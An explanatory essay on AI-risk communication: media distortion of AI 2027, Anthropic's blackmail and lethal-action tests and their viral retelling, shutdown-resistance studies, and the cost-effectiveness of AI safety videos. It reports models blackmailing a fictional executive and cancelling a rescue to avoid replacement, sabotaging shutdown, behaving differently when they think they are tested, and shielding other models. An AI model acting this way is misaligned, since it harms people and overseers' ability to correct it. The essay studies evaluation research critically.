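Media coverage simplified the date even further. The *New York Times* ran Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) under the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In Argentina, the headline of Perfil's *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* ("What the day AI kills us would be like", September 2026) said the scenario was about what could happen in 2027, although that day comes in 2030 in the scenario. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control of AI in that time unless the companies slowed down substantially, but probably wouldn't all be dead.

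Journalists also made errors when the team moved its dates back, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called them substantial in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. For example, the project's website had displayed Lifland's forecast, and reporters attributed it to Kokotajlo, who is better known. The team now displays Kokotajlo's.

The press is only partly to blame for people's fixation on the year. Lifland admitted to AXRP that the scenario's title had contributed to it more than the team had expected. Yet the full title of the November 2026 update says the explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 After All". The text is less definite, giving a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

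### Crying wolf

If 2027 passes without a superintelligence, many people will conclude that the warnings were false. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches existential risk, warned of a similar problem in 2023, soon after the first wave of public warnings. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, politicians who had supported it would be embarrassed, and people would stop listening just as the real danger might be starting. He advised communicators to say plainly that nobody knows the date, and that preparation has to start early because it takes a long time.

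Some of his readers doubted that anyone would feel misled, because AI would keep doing impressive things and people would see that it was important. Others replied that impressive and useful systems would make the danger less believable. By late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose thought this was already happening, as companies' new systems kept "not ending the world".

A common version of the objection is that people have always feared new technology. The essay "Are AI safetyists crying wolf?" finds the historical comparison weak. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel caused madness, but no credible expert thought trains would end the human race. When a few people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, physicists were united in explaining why it wouldn't. AI researchers are not united in that way.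 This is a good answer to anyone who calls AI risk just another panic, but it doesn't show that the public will be patient with a missed date, because people who have lost interest won't check which experts believed what.

The essay also reports that a search for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, including an appeal on Twitter, found none that clearly qualified. *AI 2027* is easier to prove wrong because it names months. The essay recommends making fewer and less specific forecasts, while Kokotajlo's team argues that specific ones let everybody see later who was right. The team has the better argument as far as honest inquiry goes, because a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, which is one reason critics distrust Yudkowsky's. But specific forecasts mostly help people who check the details, and they make the job harder for anyone who later has to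 persuade people who remember only the title.

A missed date should reduce trust in a forecaster, but only modestly. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 while the other gave it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the reader should be about 39% confident in the first forecaster and 61% in the second. But a reader who thought the first forecaster had promised doom in 2027 would stop listening altogether.

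Research on how people react to false tornado warnings is mixed. A statistical study of American tornadoes found more deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms, but surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States found that the local false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter. Neither result transfers easily to AI, because people in those places know tornadoes are real and have often seen the damage.

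Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have lost his audience so far, even though events have moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. The harder test will come at the end of 2027. In July 2026 his team published another scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they stress is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

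Since August 2026 the team's forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do slow it down in 2027, the year could pass uneventfully without proving the forecast wrong. Something similar happened with the Y2K bug, a flaw in how old software stored dates. Programmers spent years fixing it before 2000, very little went wrong, and many people decided there had never been a problem.

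## The blackmail experiment: from research paper to viral video

*AI 2027* describes what AI systems might do in the future. Within two months of its release, people warning about AI could also cite the behaviour of an existing system, though only in a test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a long report on the model's behaviour in safety tests. In one fictional scenario, the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's full study, *Agentic misalignment*, followed in June and covered 16 models from several developers.

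### What Anthropic tested

Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and could send emails without anyone's approval. The company's emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was going to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers had told the model to serve American interests, a goal that the company's leaders were abandoning. In another version, the model had no assigned goal but was still going to be replaced. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model.

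The table gives the results for some of the models. The last column is for a separate scenario in which a model could let the executive die. Anthropic left six models out of that test because they sometimes let him die even when the scenario gave them no motive, which suggested that they had misunderstood the situation.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Lethal action |
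|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | left out |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | left out |

The models differed a lot. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in most runs of the main version but never when it faced replacement without a goal conflict, so "to avoid being shut down" is at best a partial explanation of what it did. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

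The researchers had kept revising the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They made honest alternatives look hopeless, so that blackmail seemed the only way for the model to protect its goal. They also acknowledged a "Chekhov's gun" effect, meaning that a model may use the affair simply because the story mentions it so prominently that it seems meant to be used. Anthropic knew of no case of this behaviour in real use. The 96% is therefore the rate of blackmail in a scenario built to provoke it, and doesn't measure how often models blackmail people in real use.

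In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. In 21% of the 500 runs, it concluded that the situation was real, and it blackmailed in 55% of those. In 65% of the runs, it concluded that it was in a test, and it blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It reached neither conclusion in the remaining runs. The overall blackmail rate was therefore between about 16% and 30%, so asking the model to consider the question seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. This seems to support Yudkowsky's warning about models that can tell when they are being tested. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, and Anthropic said it couldn't be sure of any of these conclusions.

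### How "blackmail" became "murder"

The programmer Simon Willison called the blackmail one of the "most entertaining details" in the system card (Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*). The day after the release, Fortune (2025) accurately reported that the model "often turned to blackmail" in a fictional test. Other outlets were less careful. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" and notes that the finding came up in Congress. Most of the coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly.

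Nolan (2025) covered the June study under the headline *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The headline was correct, although readers could easily miss the words "up to". The Jerusalem Post later wrote that the misconduct occurred in as many as 96% of "tested scenarios". This is false, because the 96% refers to repeated runs of a single scenario.

Journalists don't deserve all the blame. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that he wanted to educate people about the risks, and asked what better way there was than a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". He described closing off the model's other options one by one until the harmful one looked best, though he pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. The experiment was partly public communication from the start, and it succeeded in that role.

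In the lethal scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and an automated system calls for help. The model can cancel the call, an ability meant for false alarms. Anthropic described this setup as "extremely contrived" and said it wanted to find out whether there were acts that models would refuse under any pressure. The legal scholar Peter Salib wrote about the result in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* in July 2025. The YouTube channel AI Explained had covered it earlier in *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, which has a 47-second chapter called "Murder", followed by one on whether the models realised the scenario was made up.

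Drew Spartz, who also adapted *AI 2027* for his channel Species, told an audience of video makers in Berkeley that his video about the experiment had flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he then found the lethal scenario in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. This is his own account, and nobody knows how the video would have done under the old title. But such a large change is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits what YouTube rewards.

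Many more people will have seen the title than watched the video, so most of them got its message from the title alone. If one in 20 displays led to a view, which is only a guess, YouTube displayed the title 200 million times.

### What the word supports

Within the story, "murder" is a reasonable word. A person who cancelled a rescue so that a trapped man would die could well face a murder charge, and seven of the ten models cancelled the rescue in more than half of their runs. The written reasoning from some of these models included the point that his death would prevent their being replaced.

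The executive, the server room and the emergency existed only as text. The result supports the claim that several leading models, playing a role in an improbable scenario, would cancel an emergency call when a man's death served their assigned goal, but not the claim that an AI tried to kill somebody. It also doesn't show whether the models acted from self-preservation or loyalty to the goal, because the lethal test always included both motives.

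A personal blog post, Playing in the World Game's *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), includes a transcript of the video. Near the start, Spartz says that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee". About 20 seconds later he explains that Anthropic had set up an experiment, but he never says that the employee was fictional. The video's list of references, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, cites a *Newsweek* article for the murder line, not Anthropic. The list still has an older title, which was no more accurate because Claude threatened an invented executive, not a researcher.

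Much of the rest is correct. Spartz accurately reports that Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers told it not to exploit personal affairs. He also matches each source to a moment in the video, which is more than most news articles offer. His worst errors are about how the researchers designed the test. He says that they "didn't even hint" at blackmail and that the prompts were "totally neutral". Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had arranged the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only option left. He also says that the "godfathers of AI" endorsed the results, but his source list dates its clips of Hinton and Bengio to 2024, before the experiment took place.

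These errors matter more than the title because a viewer who thinks "murder" sounds exaggerated may keep watching to find out what really happened, and will then hear that the researchers did nothing to encourage the model's behavior.

The claim grew again when other people reacted to the video. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, the streamer Asmongold plays it to his audience, says near the start that this is "actually happening now", and later wonders whether AI is closer to sentience than people imagine. By then he had heard Spartz explain the experiment, but Spartz never said that the victim was fictional.

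Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories about how AI could take over, because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Telling viewers a story they know is invented is arguably more honest than describing a real experiment without mentioning its artificial parts.

### The chimpanzee comparison

In July 2025 Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers who had raised apes almost as their children were sure that the animals understood language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had unknowingly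 been prompting Nim, and that Nim mostly produced strings of signs until he got food or tickles.

Summerfield and colleagues thought that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, had similar faults. Too many relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper comparison conditions, or never defined what would count as scheming. The studies also described the models in human terms that the results didn't justify.

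Their best example is the story of GPT-4 deceiving a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, which Robert Miles had retold on his channel. A researcher, not the model, had suggested hiring the worker, and the researcher had to operate the website because GPT-4 couldn't. People rarely mention these details when they tell the story. Miles tries never to say anything false, but a communicator who follows that rule can still mislead an audience if a source leaves out something important.

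Anthropic reported blackmail rates from 100 runs per model and included a comparison condition in which the blackmail disappeared, so the criticism that such research relies on anecdotes doesn't fit this study well. The criticism that the scenario is artificial does apply. Summerfield and colleagues argued that the scenario reveals little about how often models would do such things elsewhere. They compared the model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a violent gangster doesn't tell you how the actor behaves at home.

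An AI agent can send real emails while playing a role, so the comparison offers limited comfort. If a company's emails resembled the plot of a thriller and the agent responded with a threat, the person who received it wouldn't care whether the model had meant it. The comparison does cast doubt on the idea that the model has a lasting wish to survive, which is what the word "murder" suggests to most people.

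### The researchers' replies

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, welcomed much of the critique. But he told critics that the artificial conditions were "extremely front-and-centre" in Anthropic's discussion, and he was right, since they appear in the main text. He also argued that comparison conditions matter less in red-teaming, where researchers deliberately look for failures. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safety training always prevents a model from harming people. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't justify citing 96% as the chance that an AI will blackmail its user.

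Sören Mindermann, another of the study's authors, thought the critique applied to fewer papers than a quick reader might suppose. He wished machine-learning researchers had more training in designing experiments, but said the field would keep needing quick, rough studies because models change so fast. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, told Transformer that showing policymakers "scary demos" was a valid tactic as long as people kept it separate from scientific measurement. Mayne reports in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that some researchers had been making the same complaints as the institute for years, while others said in private that the institute had missed the point.

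The critique also gave opponents of regulation an argument. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited it as proof that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Lynch's remark about shocking people made this hard to deny completely. Yet Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously. Opponents of regulation could quote their criticism and leave that part out, just as the headlines had left out Anthropic's caveats.

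Hubinger disagreed most strongly about describing models in human terms. He thought avoiding such language would make papers much harder for lay readers to follow, with almost no scientific benefit. If a model plays a character, he argued, people can reasonably describe what the character wants. A commenter who agreed with him went further, arguing that it's hard to describe deception without mentioning beliefs, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself.

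In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans to test whether such wording affects readers. Most participants read neutral articles about AI that either described the systems in human terms or avoided doing so. The wording made little or no difference to their views on questions such as whether people might lose control of AI. A smaller group read articles warning of severe dangers, and their views shifted substantially. This suggests that the content of a warning matters more than a few human-like verbs. But the articles used mild phrases, such as models that "think", and participants read them only once. The experiment didn't test anything like "sociopathic AIs", a phrase from Spartz's video.

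Researchers still use such language. Fortune (2026) quotes a University of California team that studied models acting to prevent the shutdown of other models. The team suggested that the cause might be "something resembling AI solidarity".

A real incident has since made it harder to dismiss safety tests as theatre. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which also published the chimpanzee comparison, disclosed unauthorised access to the software site GitHub during its tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. GitHub is a real service, so a test had affected the outside world. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the institute's "lessons for the future" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The incident doesn't confirm the story in Spartz's video, because it happened during a test and involved neither blackmail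 nor an attempt to avoid shutdown.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Spartz's video also says that AI systems will resist being shut down even when researchers explicitly order them to allow it. This claim comes from Jeffrey Ladish's nonprofit, Palisade Research, which in 2025 posted results from a test in which models solving maths problems learned that their computer was about to shut down. Some sabotaged the shutdown and carried on working. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions made this rarer but often didn't stop it.

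A team at Google DeepMind then built a similar test to look for the cause. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of runs when it had no advance warning. With a warning that it should allow the shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even after learning that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models also complied every time, in 500 runs each. The team concluded that the behaviour came from ambiguity about which of two instructions took priority, and that the test offered little evidence of a survival drive.

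With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for those exact instructions is probably below 0.3%, but this doesn't show that clear instructions always work. DeepMind's team found Palisade's clearer wording less effective than their own, so a small change in phrasing mattered. A developer can't count on finding the right phrasing for every situation in advance.

The two teams disagree less than their readers did. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and they agree that the main cause was a drive to finish the task. Their later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), gives this explanation in its title. It covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, some of which interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. But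 the models varied widely, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Spartz said that AIs "will" resist, when it would have been accurate to say that some models sometimes do.

The theory of AI risk also predicts that an unfinished task would lead a machine to resist being shut down. Miles's tea-making robot fights to keep its stop button from being pressed for the same reason, without any fear of death. DeepMind's finding therefore counts against the popular idea of a machine that wants to live, but much less against the original argument. It is still disputed whether such reasoning will become stronger as models take on longer tasks, and one test with maths problems can't settle that.

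### Do corrections catch up?

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, studied how quickly people ask for evidence in online discussions of AI agents. Between 1 January and 6 February 2026, they collected 865 threads from r/moltbook, a Reddit community mostly for speculation about agents, and r/openclaw, a community for people using them. They recorded when a comment first contained a sign of checking, such as a web link or a request for a source, and compared the top quarter of threads by score with the rest.

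They conclude that checking in popular threads is "significantly delayed or entirely absent". Checking was indeed delayed in the popular threads that somebody eventually checked. In r/moltbook, the typical delay was about four hours in popular threads and 20 minutes in others. In r/openclaw, the typical first check was immediate in both groups, but the slowest quarter took at least four hours in popular threads and only about five minutes in the rest.

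The second half is misleading because popular threads were more likely to be checked, about twice as likely in r/moltbook and also more likely in r/openclaw. The table uses the study's figures for r/moltbook but counts every thread, including those nobody checked.

| Time since posting | Popular threads checked | Other threads checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
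| End of study | 33% | 16% |

Popular threads were only slightly behind after one hour and were ahead by the sixth hour. The longer delay may partly reflect how long people keep commenting. A discussion that ends after half an hour can't receive its first request for evidence the next day.

The study has other limits. A thread needed only about three to five points to count as popular, so a "popular" thread could be tiny compared with a video that has millions of views. The search also counted the word "source" wherever it appeared, so a remark about open-source software could count as a check. Shi and DiFranzo looked for requests for evidence, but didn't measure whether the original claims were true, whether anyone corrected them, or whether readers changed their minds. Other research they cite suggests that false claims can keep influencing people after a correction, and that late corrections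 may work less well.

Anthropic published its caveats about the blackmail experiment in the same post as the full results, and the British critique appeared within weeks, so the delay wasn't the main problem. The blog posted its transcript of Spartz's video in November 2025, four months after that critique, and the transcript still includes the claim that the researchers hadn't even hinted at blackmail.

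## Paying for video: sponsorships, fellowships and what a minute of viewing costs

Drew Spartz knew how to turn a research paper into a video that millions of people would click on. Most AI safety organisations lack that skill, and in 2025 several started paying people who have it.

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million views. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators were a big part of how people now get information.

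According to Spartz, advertisers on long YouTube videos pay roughly $3 to $10 per 1,000 views through YouTube, and a sponsor who deals directly with the creator usually pays five to ten times as much. He estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that a video with a million views might earn $30,000 to $70,000 from a sponsor. At those rates, 1.6 million views would cost a sponsor about $50,000 to $110,000.

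The Future of Life Institute launched a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. Its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that wealthy donors spent over the previous decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

The Frame Fellowship trained experienced creators instead of buying individual videos. For eight weeks, 60% of what its fellows posted had to be about AI's impact on society. A video about automation at work counted as much as one about extinction, and fellows could reach their own conclusions. The group of about a dozen included former climate activists and someone who had recently made videos about books. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and Jeffrey Ladish gave his warning about jargon at the fellowship's closing event.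 He had developed his own approach by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. When he told them "I think we might all die", they usually wanted to hear more. The method may work less well on TikTok, where viewers can scroll past.

One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT and mostly covers AI's effect on jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, and many viewers are in East Africa or the African diaspora. Miles's technical videos and researchers' arguments on X were unlikely to reach many of these people. Her subject is also closer to what the Seismic Foundation found the public worries about.

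Mox, the San Francisco venue, advertised a larger programme that would pay twenty creators to work full-time for three months. It told funders that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of viewers' attention.

### How the cost measure works

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to calculate such figures in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). Global health funders can compare charities by the cost of giving someone an extra year of healthy life. Abramovitch wanted a similar unit for AI safety and started with YouTube because its view counts are public.

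A viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person. Abramovitch and Chen multiply viewer-minutes by three weights and divide the result by the cost:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message alignment

When creators didn't supply their own figures, Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watched a third of each video. He counted the creator's working time as a cost even if nobody had paid for it, and subtracted any advertising and sponsorship income.

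The audience weight is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world. It is higher for viewers who have more influence or money, or who are about to choose a career. Most audiences should get a weight between 1 and 10, but an audience of only the US president could get as much as a billion.

Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. The video's fidelity is a quarter if a funder would trade four minutes of it for one minute of Miles's. This weight covers how well the video conveys its message and how important the message is, so it overlaps somewhat with the next weight.

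Message alignment measures how far the funder agrees with a video's message, and is unrelated to AI alignment. It ranges from 1 for the message the funder most wants people to hear to −1 for its opposite. A funder who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety would score a video calling for a pause on AI at 0.5 if they valued that message half as much. Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible could use the same formula and give most of these channels negative scores.

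### Robert Miles's score

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's channel, and that it had cost $1 million (ten years of work at $100,000 a year). Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, the highest of any channel, because everyone Abramovitch had asked about AI safety YouTubers named Miles first. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition, and his overall weight of 12 implies that his message alignment is also 1. His score is therefore 31.6 minutes per dollar × 12, or about 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch considered 150 to 300 typical of a good channel.

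Miles replied that the score was too low by a factor of roughly 13 to 15, depending on whether his earliest work counted. He had received only about $300,000 in grants, and his own channel had 46.4 million viewer-minutes. Abramovitch had also left out his Computerphile appearances, which Miles estimated at another 97 million. The table keeps all three weights and changes only the minutes and the cost.

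| Viewer-minutes counted | Cost | Score per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (first estimate, own channel) | $1 million | 379 |
| 46.4 million (Miles's figure, own channel) | $1 million | 557 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $1 million | 1,724 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 5,747 |

The last row is too generous to Miles. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of the time Miles had worked without a grant, and the other creators had to count their unpaid time too. Computerphile also spent its own time and money on the videos it made with Miles, so anyone who counts their viewing minutes should also count that time and money. But some of his grant money went to projects other than videos. A fair score probably lies between the second and third rows, which differ by a factor of three.

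### Rational Animations and AI in Context

Rational Animations had spent $4,395,132, about a quarter more than Abramovitch had first estimated from public grants. AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, had spent about $126,000 on its video about *AI 2027*, including roughly $75,000 in staff time.

Michael Dickens, who commented on the post, recalculated the results without weights and found that AI in Context had got about 36 views per dollar and Rational Animations about 5. Rational Animations came eighth with or without the weights because it had spent so much. Its low ranking therefore doesn't depend on Abramovitch's opinion of its audience, which he gave a weight of 4.

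The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets one very successful video against the entire output of an older channel. Chana Messinger, who works on AI in Context, warned readers to expect its later videos to do less well. The next one, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost about $174,000 and had 2.7 million views by the end of 2025. By then the first video had 8.9 million views, and 80,000 Hours had raised its cost estimate for that video to $160,000. Together the two videos got about 35 views per dollar, which kept the channel in the lead, but two videos are too few to predict how a third will do.

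AI in Context spent over $100,000 on a single video, while other channels typically spent $10,000 to $20,000, yet it still scored well on value. Before collecting the data, Chen might have guessed that making many cheap videos would give the best value. AI in Context's makers think a strong story and an unusually cinematic look helped. Rational Animations also spends heavily on its visuals, so money alone doesn't explain the difference in scores.

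### How much the scores move

Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI safety on TikTok, replied that his account's score should be 389, not 18. He wrote that Abramovitch had underestimated his viewing time by about a factor of ten and had listed a cost of $24,000, when Trazzi had done only four weeks of grant work at $2,000 a week.

Abramovitch wouldn't change the cost because he thought Trazzi should count all of his about 13 weeks of posting at the same rate, or creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. Trazzi accepted $26,000 for the sake of argument and supplied a total of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, which gives 160 per dollar.

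Trazzi first described the 18 and the 389 as quality-adjusted, but his later comments show that they are plain viewer-minutes per dollar. He and Abramovitch also disagreed about the TikTok account's overall quality weight, which Abramovitch set at 0.1. Trazzi thought it should be 2, then halved that after another commenter doubted that anything on TikTok could have a fidelity of 0.9. The account gets 1.8 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's original figures and about 160 with Trazzi's final ones, nearly 90 times as many.

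An error about the Future of Life Institute's podcast was almost as large. Abramovitch had divided 17 million views by a budget of $500,000 to get 34 views per dollar. Trazzi pointed out that those views were for the institute's whole channel, and that about 12 million came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He counted about a million views for the podcast. If the budget was for the podcast alone, the podcast got about 2 views per dollar, which moves it from near the top of Dickens's list to near the bottom.

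Subtracting income from costs causes a different problem. The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, had costs of about $750,000 and income of about $500,000, so Abramovitch divided its viewing time by $250,000. If its income had been $700,000, its score would have been five times as high with the same audience. A podcast that covered all its costs would have an infinite score. Abramovitch admitted that this case "somewhat breaks" his formulas. The result makes some sense for a donor, though, because a show that can pay for itself needs no donations.

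One reader of Austin and Abramovitch's version on the Manifund newsletter suggested using Anthropic's videos instead of Miles's as the reference point for fidelity. That would change every score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged.

Chen was more confident in the ranking than in the value of any single score. The corrections suggest the opposite, since they moved several channels a long way up or down, while the general finding that online video is cheap holds up fairly well. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. By Abramovitch's estimates, YouTube advertising buys about 8, and so does a Super Bowl advertisement. Even the lowest estimate for Miles is about 32 before any weights. (Abramovitch compared the advertisements with weighted scores for the channels, which makes the gap look larger than it is.)

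Chen works at Manifund, a platform that has funded AI safety videos and was considering a creator fellowship at Mox, so he had some stake in the result. But the post invited readers to enter their own weights, and its data were open enough for Trazzi and Dickens to find the problems. Abramovitch also advised against moving large amounts of money based on it.

### Short videos and long ones

The formula treats ten people who each watch one minute as equal to one person who watches ten minutes. Dickens objected that someone's first minute on a subject probably matters far more than their hundredth. Trazzi's TikTok account got 217 views per dollar, by far the most, but ranked fifth when Dickens combined views with viewing time.

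Abramovitch asked him when he had ever acted because of a video shorter than a minute, and said he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching an hour-long video to 100 million watching a two-minute one, but was unsure about 4 million. This implies that he values a view of the hour-long video at about 17 to 25 times a view of the two-minute one, although it is 30 times as long. Dickens thought value might grow with the logarithm of viewing time. The longer view would then be worth only about four to six times as much, depending on the exact formula, and short videos would compare much better.

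Spartz said that advertisers, who have a financial reason to judge the value of a view correctly, pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a longer one. He had decided against making short videos because, he said, their creators have very little influence over their audiences. Some of the price gap is due to length. If people watch three minutes of a typical YouTube video and 20 seconds of a short one, a price nine times lower per view is the same price per minute.

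Matt Brooks, another commenter, doubted that people act on a single video, whatever its length. He thought the main value of a short clip was that the app would then show the viewer more videos on the same subject. Trazzi agreed that people need repeated exposure. He listened to an interview about *AI 2027*, read the scenario and watched two videos about it before he felt he had properly absorbed it.

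His most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched to the end, and 11,000 started following him. That is less than 1% of viewers, but a lot of people for a clip that cost very little to make. Nobody knows how many of them went on to watch anything longer.

### Counting actions instead of minutes

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if funders want viewers to act. His main example is *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a May 2025 video by the small YouTube channel Siliconversations. The trick is to use a ControlAI web page that helps people email their political representatives. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

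ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. After talking to both teams, Trazzi believes it produced far fewer emails than the smaller video. Even 2,000 emails would be only one for every 700 views. He thinks the smaller one did better because emailing was its entire subject, and the creator kept coming back to it instead of leaving a link under a general explanation.

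Trazzi proposed replacing viewing time in the formula with views multiplied by actions per view. The views cancel out, because 80,000 views times one action per 40 views is 2,000 actions. His measure is therefore a weighted count of actions, so a funder could calculate it without counting views.

Viewers' actions are easier to connect to political results than minutes watched, but the number of actions depends heavily on what the creator asks for. Sending a prepared email takes 17 seconds, while changing career can take years, and the person may no longer remember which video started it. A funder who paid only for actions would get many videos asking for emails and few like Miles's. Trazzi recognized this problem and suggested comparing videos only with others that do the same job, such as introducing the subject or informing people already in the field. The effect of 2,000 emails is also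 unclear, since a politician's office may give little weight to bulk messages from the same web page.

A commenter called lilly made a more general objection to viewer-minutes, arguing that a video helps only if it changes what somebody knows or does. In this view, a year of healthy life is valuable in itself, but a viewer-minute is more like a mosquito net that a charity has handed out, which helps only if someone sleeps under it.

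Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, pointed out that YouTube's statistics don't measure whether viewers understood a video. He suggested videos that stop to ask questions. In his own workshops on AI, the share of participants who compared AI's importance to the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40% by the end. Percy acknowledged that he has an interest in promoting the format. His figures also show a change of opinion rather than learning, and a persuasive video full of mistakes could produce the same change. A better test would ask factual questions some weeks later, such as whether the executive in Anthropic's blackmail experiment was a real person. Spartz's video, with 10 million views, would score very well on viewing time, but many of its viewers would probably get that question wrong.

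80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour of reading its website. By its own figures, the *AI 2027* video cost 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. The organisation considers even $33 reasonable compared with its other programmes, but a range that wide doesn't help much in choosing between two videos.

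### When the message is paid for

A sponsor who pays a popular creator is partly buying the trust viewers already have in that person. If viewers later feel that the sponsor bought the creator's opinion, the creator may lose that trust and the sponsor's cause may look dishonest.

The usual safeguard is disclosure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission tells people who are paid to endorse a product to disclose the payment where viewers will notice it. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and shows viewers a short notice. These rules work best when one company pays for one advertisement, and are harder to apply to a fellowship that supports someone for eight weeks and requires 60% of their posts to be about AI. The fellowship doesn't pay for any particular video, but its money affects what viewers see, and someone who comes across a single clip may not know the fellowship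 exists.

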